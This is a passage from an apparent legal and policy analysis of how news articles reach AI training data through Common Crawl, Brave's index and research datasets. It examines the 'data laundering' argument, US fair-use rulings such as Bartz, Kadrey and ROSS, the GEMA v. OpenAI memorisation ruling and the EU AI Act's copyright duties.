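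The explanation is only partly convincing. A WARC file is a series of separate records, so a program can copy every record except the unwanted ones into a new file. This would take a lot of work, because the archive runs to petabytes and every index that stores the position of a page would need rebuilding. But the format allows deletion, and whether to do it is a choice about how to run the archive. Digital Applied reports that more than two million Dutch articles were removed after action by the anti-piracy group BREIN in November 2025. If that is right, Common Crawl can remove articles in bulk.

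Filtering the search tool also mainly affects publishers, who will probably use it to check whether their articles are still in the dataset. AI developers will probably download the files in bulk, and those files still contain the articles.

Skrenta also repeated that the crawler does not go behind paywalls. *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*, a mailing-list discussion (Sebastian, Morris and Hanna, 2022), lists restraints on the crawler, including that it never runs JavaScript. The crawler therefore saves the full text of articles that are hidden only by a script.

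In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of a group of publishers. The Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* lists demands that Common Crawl remove articles on request, prohibit AI uses in its terms, and warn users that unauthorised use of listed sites breaches those terms. The Alliance also wants Common Crawl to state on its website that it does not own the articles and cannot authorise anyone to use them.

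The publishers were therefore asking for both deletion and a stricter user clause. The proposed statement would stop a developer from arguing that Common Crawl had given it permission. A ban on AI uses would be harder to enforce, because the publishers are not parties to the terms and would depend on Common Crawl to sue the companies that use its archive.

Digital Content Next went further in a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026 (3 June, according to Digital Applied), demanding that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and delete what it already had. Tobitt reports that the letter makes three kinds of accusation. Common Crawl's terms would help it against only one.

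| Accusation | Whose conduct it concerns | Effect of the user clause |
|---|---|---|
| Creating and distributing datasets of members' articles | Common Crawl's | None |
| Sharing them with AI companies, knowing that they reproduce the articles | Common Crawl's and the companies' | Some evidence against inducement |
| Misleading publishers about removals | Common Crawl's | None |

After *Cox*, the accusation about AI companies is weak if it rests only on Common Crawl's knowledge. The letter also says that Common Crawl actively markets its datasets to for-profit companies to develop AI, which is closer to inducement. Common Crawl's terms against illegal use would help it answer that claim, but its statement that commercial use is allowed would not.

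Common Crawl has received donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishers might cite these donations to argue for vicarious liability, but they would have to show that the money came from the infringement. Skrenta wrote that donations from organisations including AI companies cover a small fraction of Common Crawl's needs and give donors no control over the archive.

The claim about creating and distributing datasets is the most serious, because it does not depend on anyone else's conduct. Common Crawl's main defence would be fair use, and it has a better case than a commercial archive because it charges nothing and supports a wide range of research. But it gives the public complete articles, and the letter accuses it of helping AI companies build substitutes for the publishers' products. Fair use would be no defence to the accusation that Common Crawl falsely told publishers their articles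 were gone, because that accusation does not depend on copyright.

Skrenta declined to comment on the letter but told a Common Crawl forum that the organisation was helping to develop open standards through which websites can state their preferences. Neither trade body appears to have sued. Common Crawl has continued to crawl, and released 2.17 billion more pages in its September 2026 archive. It has also put part of the archive on Hugging Face as an experiment. Publishers that have made little progress with Common Crawl could send a takedown notice to Hugging Face, or to Amazon, whose servers hold the main archive. As hosts, both companies have a reason to respond.

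### The newspapers' case against Brave

On 2 November 2026 the New York Times sued Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, in federal court in Manhattan. Hours later the owners of the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed their own suit there. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* describes the accusation that Brave scraped copyrighted news from the internet and sold it to AI companies. The three regional papers call Brave an AI "fence", meaning a seller of stolen goods.

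Both cases concern the Brave Index, a collection of more than 30 billion web pages. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Brave sells access to the index through an API, and that both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. The publishers say Brave has never revealed its crawler's name, so they cannot block it in robots.txt. The regional papers claim direct, contributory and vicarious copyright infringement, circumvention of technical protections and unjust enrichment.

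The accusations of helping others are stronger against Brave than they would be against Infini-News or Common Crawl:

| | Infini-News | Common Crawl | Brave, as the publishers describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | Free | Paid |
| Commercial use | Prohibited | Not excluded | Sold to AI companies |
| Crawler | Uses Common Crawl's | Named, so sites can block it | Name not disclosed |

Brave's marketing describes training and supporting large language models as the most common uses of its interface. The newspapers also cite a Brave blog post saying that Anthropic used the interface to train its chatbot Claude 2. Under *Cox*, a court could treat such marketing as the active encouragement that Sony failed to show. Payment from AI companies could also supply the financial interest that vicarious liability requires, if access to the articles attracts those companies.

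Brave can argue that its index has many lawful uses, since search engines need an index, and that its marketing promoted only lawful uses. If courts find that its customers' training was fair use, the contributory and vicarious claims over that training will fail.

The direct claim would survive such a finding because it concerns Brave's own copying and sale of the articles. Not every unlicensed copy infringes copyright, although the newspapers' lawyer, Steven Lieberman, says that "buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate". Brave may have had a fair use defence for copying pages to run a search engine, but not for selling the same pages to AI developers.

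## When research datasets are used to train commercial models

Brave allegedly charges AI companies for copied articles, but developers can also get news text free from datasets that universities and non-profits compiled for research. Critics call the commercial use of these datasets "data laundering". They argue that researchers collect the text under privileges that companies lack, a company builds a product from it, and nobody is held responsible for the copying.

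### The data laundering argument

Andy Baio, an American technologist and blogger, argued in *AI Data Laundering* (2022) that companies which leave data collection and training to non-commercial bodies can "avoid accountability and potential legal liability". He was writing soon after Meta announced Make-A-Video, a system that generates short videos from written descriptions. Its training data included some 10 million preview clips from the stock agency Shutterstock, for which Willison (2022) presented a search engine in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*. Researchers at the University of Oxford had compiled that dataset, relying on Britain's copyright exception for non-commercial research.

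The argument has four steps:

1. The law lets a university or non-profit collect works that a company could not lawfully collect.
2. The university or non-profit releases the collection, and companies can obtain it.
3. A company trains a commercial model on the collection.
4. The company therefore gains material that the law would have denied it, and rights holders cannot hold it responsible.

Researchers have a legal advantage in the EU, where a university may mine an article even if the publisher has opted out. Their advantage is smaller in the United States, where a non-profit purpose helps under the first fair use factor but no rule reserves this kind of copying for researchers. Common Crawl therefore has to rely on fair use, as a company would.

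Companies benefit from Common Crawl mainly in practical ways. If a newspaper blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2023 but not Common Crawl's, its new articles still went into an archive that OpenAI could download. The archive also holds articles from years when few publishers blocked AI crawlers. The newspaper's server logs show only Common Crawl's visits, so the publisher cannot tell which companies later used its text.

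Research-only terms do little to keep a dataset from companies, because the restriction often disappears as others copy the data and build on it. The EU's rule against preferential access for companies that influence a research body hardly affects open datasets, because those companies get the same access as everyone else.

### How much research data companies use

C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, is an example of how hard it can be to say who is laundering what data. Researchers at Google designed the filter and trained a language model on the filtered text. Google published the code for recreating the dataset, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, ran the code and put the files online. Ai2's *c4* on Hugging Face has an ODC-BY licence, an open licence that permits commercial use but covers only the database, not the pages in it. One part of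 the dataset, "realnewslike", contains only text from a list of news sites.

The data therefore passed from one non-profit to a company and then to another non-profit, which offers it to everyone. Google did not need a research body to shield it, because it had already made its own copy. Smaller companies benefited more, because they could download the finished dataset without paying to process a crawl.

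Hugging Face counted nearly 200,000 downloads of C4 in July and August 2024. The figure shows heavy use, but not how much of it was commercial, because it does not distinguish companies from students. It also counts requests rather than people, and many requests fetch only a small sample, because programmers often use C4 text to calibrate compressed versions of existing models.

In a 2023 analysis quoted by onfocus (2023), the Washington Post found the copyright symbol more than 200 million times in C4. This count is only a rough sign of how much protected text C4 contains, because a work can have copyright without the symbol, and the symbol does not prove that anyone registered the work. The Post also found that five of the ten sites that contributed most to C4 were news outlets.

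The best evidence that companies depend on such data is what their models were trained on. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* examined 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% were trained on Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the dataset for OpenAI's GPT-3, but 60% of the training mix because OpenAI sampled its other sources more often. Many developers have since stopped describing their data in such detail, so a similar count would be hard for the newest models.

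Critics also point to Common Crawl's funding. Card's *Financing Common Crawl* reports that Common Crawl had only two donors from 2007 to 2022. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, gave about $4 million through his foundation, and Microsoft gave $155,000 around the middle of that period. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023, about as much as Elbaz gave in an average year.

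Common Crawl had been running for more than a decade before either company donated, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, three years before its gift, so the dates do not suggest that AI companies set up the archive to collect data for them. The donations were modest compared with present costs, which Common Crawl's director put at "millions of dollars", according to PPC Land. If that means at least $2 million a year, the two gifts covered no more than a quarter of one year's costs. They show that companies which benefit from the archive now help to pay for it, which would matter if they provided more of its budget.

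### Whether the company escapes responsibility

A company that trains a commercial model on a research dataset makes its own copies and needs its own legal defence for them. The WebVid dataset listed the addresses and captions of Shutterstock's clips, so anyone who trained on the clips had to download them from Shutterstock. Oxford's exception for non-commercial research could not cover Meta's downloads. A company that uses a full-text corpus such as Infini-News also makes copies, though it downloads the text from Hugging Face instead of the newspaper.

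American courts have long refused to let a business rely on someone else's non-commercial purpose to justify its own copying. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against a Michigan copy shop that sold photocopied course packs to students. The shop argued that the students' use was educational, but the court looked at the shop's own use, which was commercial. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, the US Supreme Court confirmed that the same copying can be fair use for one purpose but not for another.

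Publishers have also sued companies over training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft but not Common Crawl, although its complaint describes Common Crawl as a major source of the training text.

The laundering argument is stronger when the non-profit also trains the model. Researchers at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich helped to develop Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI supplied computing power. If a university trains a model and a company receives only the weights, the company never copies the training data. It infringes only if the weights contain a copy of protected works, and courts in London and Munich have disagreed on whether they do. A rights holder could try to show that the company directed the university's work, but that is difficult if the university chose the project.

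Companies also answer the charge of data laundering by arguing that, if training is fair use, they could have collected the text themselves. The reasoning is sound, but whether training is fair use is still disputed.

Open datasets also serve people who have no commercial aim. Mozilla credits Common Crawl with making language model research more open, though it also criticises the biased, toxic and copyrighted material in its data. The largest companies have their own crawlers and can pay for licences, so independent researchers would lose more than Google would if non-profits stopped publishing web data. Similarly, the newer technical barriers that sites use to keep AI companies out also obstruct social scientists, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Threaten Independent Social Media Research*.

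This is a good reason to let non-profits collect and share data, but it does not justify what a company later does with that data. A legislature could protect the archive while requiring commercial users to pay.

### Does the source of the data matter in US courts?

Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about this within two days in June 2025. Both cases involved books, and both companies had used Books3, the book collection in The Pile. An independent programmer compiled Books3, and EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, distributed it.

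In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup considered each use of the books separately:

- Training language models on the books was fair use, because the purpose was very different from that of the books themselves.
- Buying printed books, scanning them and destroying the paper copies was also fair use.
- Downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not.

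Alsup gave Books3 no extra leniency for coming from the research community. He noted that the Anthropic co-founder who downloaded it knew it was assembled from unauthorised copies. The later class action covered two larger pirate libraries but left out Books3 because its records were too poor to identify the works.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement binds only the parties and sets no precedent, but it has shown developers that how they acquire data can cost them more than the training.

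In *Kadrey v. Meta*, where Meta had also used pirate libraries, Judge Vince Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training, because their ultimate purpose was to train a model. He thought the source could still matter, for example if downloading had helped the people who ran the library to continue their copying, but he had no evidence of that. That reasoning would be relevant to a company that pays for a collector's work and then uses what the collector gathers.

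Meta won, but Chhabria limited the decision to thirteen authors who had argued their case badly. He thought training would be unlawful in many circumstances because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals, but the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of this. Alsup rejected the same theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well produces more competition for authors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depends on its own evidence.

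A newspaper that sued over training on a scraped corpus would probably find it harder than the authors in *Bartz* did to argue that its work was acquired unlawfully. Common Crawl is not a pirate library and collected most of its articles from pages anyone could open. The newspaper's best examples of unlawful acquisition would be subscriber-only articles. It might do better on market harm than the authors in *Kadrey*, because it can measure how many readers stop visiting its site.

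#### The Third Circuit's ruling in ROSS

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that it was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. ROSS had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court judgments. Anyone may copy the judgments, but ROSS also used headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database.

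ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions to compile its training data. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The writers took thousands of the questions from headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, upheld the lower court's finding that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes.

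ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS could also have written its own questions from the approximately ten million judgments it had. The judges reasoned that copying can be justified when it is necessary, but not just because it is easier.

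The ruling touches on data laundering, but the judges did not have to decide whether ROSS was responsible for its contractors' copying, because ROSS did not dispute it. A company that commissions a dataset should still expect to be held responsible for the copying done to make it. A company that downloads a dataset somebody else made for their own reasons is responsible only for its own copies, not for how the dataset was made.

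The judges also discussed good faith in a footnote. Brinsa describes how ROSS employees tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login and with a student account whose user hid their employer. The judges held this against ROSS to the extent that good faith matters in fair use. Someone who gives a false university affiliation to get access to a gated research corpus would be in a similar position.

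The decision is less useful to publishers than its outcome suggests. In *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Jahner (2026) pointed out before the hearing that ROSS did not build a generative model, the headnotes involved little creativity, and the product competed directly with Westlaw. The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect its reasoning to be tested in the pending cases. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), who writes for a group that represents rights holders, argues that the ruling's fair use analysis should worry those defendants. Authors Alliance, a group that supports wider access to knowledge, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in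 Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

For news, the strongest parallel to ROSS is a company that trains a tool to monitor or summarise the press and sells it to the publishers' customers. Developers can argue that, unlike ROSS, they have no free substitute for modern journalism, and publishers can reply that they sell licences. Indie Hackers reports that the founders of Pleias, a French company that publishes openly licensed training data, reject the claim that large models need copyrighted text.

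#### The Copyright Office and research data

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, addressed data gathered for research in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). According to *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein, the Office considers more than who compiled the data. If a company commercially deploys a model trained on a non-commercial dataset, that can count in the fair use analysis.

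The Office therefore partly agrees with critics of data laundering, since it thinks a dataset's non-commercial origin should not decide whether later commercial training is lawful. But it does not consider such training unlawful in general. It expects training on a large and diverse dataset to be transformative in many cases, and regards models used for research or analysis as the easiest to defend. It is least sympathetic to companies that use illegally obtained works to produce competing content.

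Courts need not follow the report. The Copyright Office released it as a "pre-publication" version in May 2025, one day after President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress and a day before he reportedly dismissed the Office's head, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). The Office promised a final version without substantive changes.

#### What a research-only label changes

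A research-only label does not decide whether training infringes copyright, because whoever applied it usually does not own the articles. One company might train on Infini-News, whose terms forbid commercial use, while another trains on the same articles from FineNews-unfiltered, whose licence permits it. Neither would have the publishers' permission, and a US court would apply the same four fair-use factors to both.

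The label can affect what a court thinks the company knew. A company that ignored a warning that publishers own the text will struggle to show good faith, and if it loses, the warning could help prove wilful infringement, which raises the maximum statutory damages. A permissive label can help a company show that it made an honest mistake. Good faith probably matters little to fair use, since the Supreme Court expressed doubt in 2021 that it has any role there.

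### The news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The most important pending case for news text is *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* in New York, which combines suits by the New York Times, other newspapers and many authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times alleges that its website was the largest proprietary source in a filtered part of Common Crawl, contributing 100 million tokens, and that ChatGPT can repeat long passages of its articles. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed most of the publishers' claims to proceed.

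The court is now considering fair use, and Esfandiari (2026) reports in *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* that OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings by outside supporters who urge the court to rule in its favour. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes the same case publicly in *AI and Copyrights* (2026). Williams (2026) notes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of early November 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

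The location of the case could help the publishers. A judge in New York must follow the federal appeals court there, which ruled in 1994 that scientists at the oil company Texaco could not rely on fair use to photocopy journal articles for their files. The scientists were doing research, but the judges gave weight to the company's commercial interest and to the licence fees that publishers could have collected. The court also counted lost licence fees against TVEyes in 2018.

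Both California judges refused to count lost fees for training licences. They thought the argument was circular, because publishers can charge for training only if the law already requires permission. In New York, the publishers can answer that a market for these licences exists. OpenAI has paid for licences from the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others, and the Times has licensed its articles to Amazon.

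OpenAI can cite favourable decisions from the same appeals court on Google's book scanning and on HathiTrust. Those cases involved tools that helped people find books and did not write competing books. The newspapers will say that a chatbot that summarises the day's news is a closer substitute, and OpenAI will answer that nobody owns facts. The dispute over how the text was collected matters less because, although OpenAI used Common Crawl, the claims concern OpenAI's own copies.

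Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 and accused it of getting around technical protections as well as copying. If they can prove that it got around the protections, that claim would not depend on whether training is fair use.

### Memorised text and *GEMA v. OpenAI*

European courts can also hold the company liable for what its model contains. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

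The court's reasoning ran as follows:

1. OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, since they could produce them without looking them up and the texts were too long for this to be chance.
2. The memorised lyrics were copies, even though they existed only as numerical values spread through the model.
3. The general text and data mining (TDM) exception did not cover those copies. It allows copying in order to analyse a work, and storing the lyrics in the model went further than analysis.
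4. The chatbot's answers were further copies. OpenAI was responsible for them, because users had asked only simple questions.

This does not depend on who collected the lyrics. Even if a non-profit compiled the dataset lawfully under the research exception and a company trained on it lawfully under the general exception, on the Munich court's view the company would still infringe if its model kept the text. The decision therefore closes much of the loophole of model-level laundering, at least in Germany, because a company that receives only the weights could also be copying the text they contain.

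The effect on news is harder to predict. Language models are much more likely to memorise text that recurs in their training data, and songs appear on thousands of lyrics sites. Most newspaper articles appear only once or twice, but agency reports are printed by many papers, and Infini-News keeps every paper's copy. A developer that removed duplicates before training would reduce the risk of memorisation without harming the model much.

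The Munich ruling comes from a court of first instance, and the London High Court reached a different result on Stable Diffusion, partly because nobody showed that the model stored Getty's photographs. A publisher relying on the Munich ruling therefore has to show that a particular model can reproduce particular articles.

### Copyright duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including the makers of large language models. Two of these duties concern copyright. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

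The first duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect publishers' opt-outs. The Act mentions using "state-of-the-art technologies" to do this, but does not specify what a developer must do about a dataset that someone else crawled. The more natural reading is that the policy covers all the training data, whoever gathered it. A developer could argue that the policy need only cover its own crawler, but that would leave out much of the text in use and let a company avoid the duty by downloading text it could not collect itself.

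The other duty is to publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's template, from July 2025, asks for different details depending on how the developer got the data:

| Source of the text | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, such as Common Crawl | Name and link for each large one, meaning over 3% of the public data used of that type; a general description of the rest |
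| The developer's own crawling | The crawlers' names, the period, and the top tenth of domains by volume, with a lower requirement for small companies |
| Licensed datasets | Whether the developer has licences from rights holders and for what type of content |

The list of domains covers only pages that the developer or its contractors crawled. A newspaper whose articles reached a model through Infini-News would therefore find at most the dataset's name in the summary, not its own. It could then search the dataset for its site, which is easy with an open index and much harder if the files are gated. Still, the summary lets a publisher learn that a company used the dataset, which removes some of the secrecy that makes data laundering attractive.

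According to the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should monitor whether developers meet their duties but not assess the training data work by work. A publisher cannot claim compensation under the Act and would have to sue for copyright infringement.

Developers that publish their models under open licences still have to meet both duties, although the Act exempts most of them from some of its other paperwork. The Act does not cover models made solely for scientific research until someone puts them on the market. A company therefore cannot avoid the duties by selling a model that a university trained for it.

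The preamble also states that the copyright duty applies wherever a model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. This is the most contested part of the law. A preamble can guide the interpretation of the articles but cannot create duties on its own, and Article 53 refers only to EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Virginia. On a narrow reading, a company that trained its model there would have no EU opt-outs to respect.

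Supporters of the wider reading can argue that the EU is regulating a product, not foreign copying. It already restricts the sale of cosmetics that companies tested on animals outside Europe. The duty would also have little effect under the narrow reading, since many of the largest developers train mostly in the United States. Under the wider reading, a company that trained on Infini-News in Virginia and sold the model in Germany would have to respect opt-outs that the dataset does not record.
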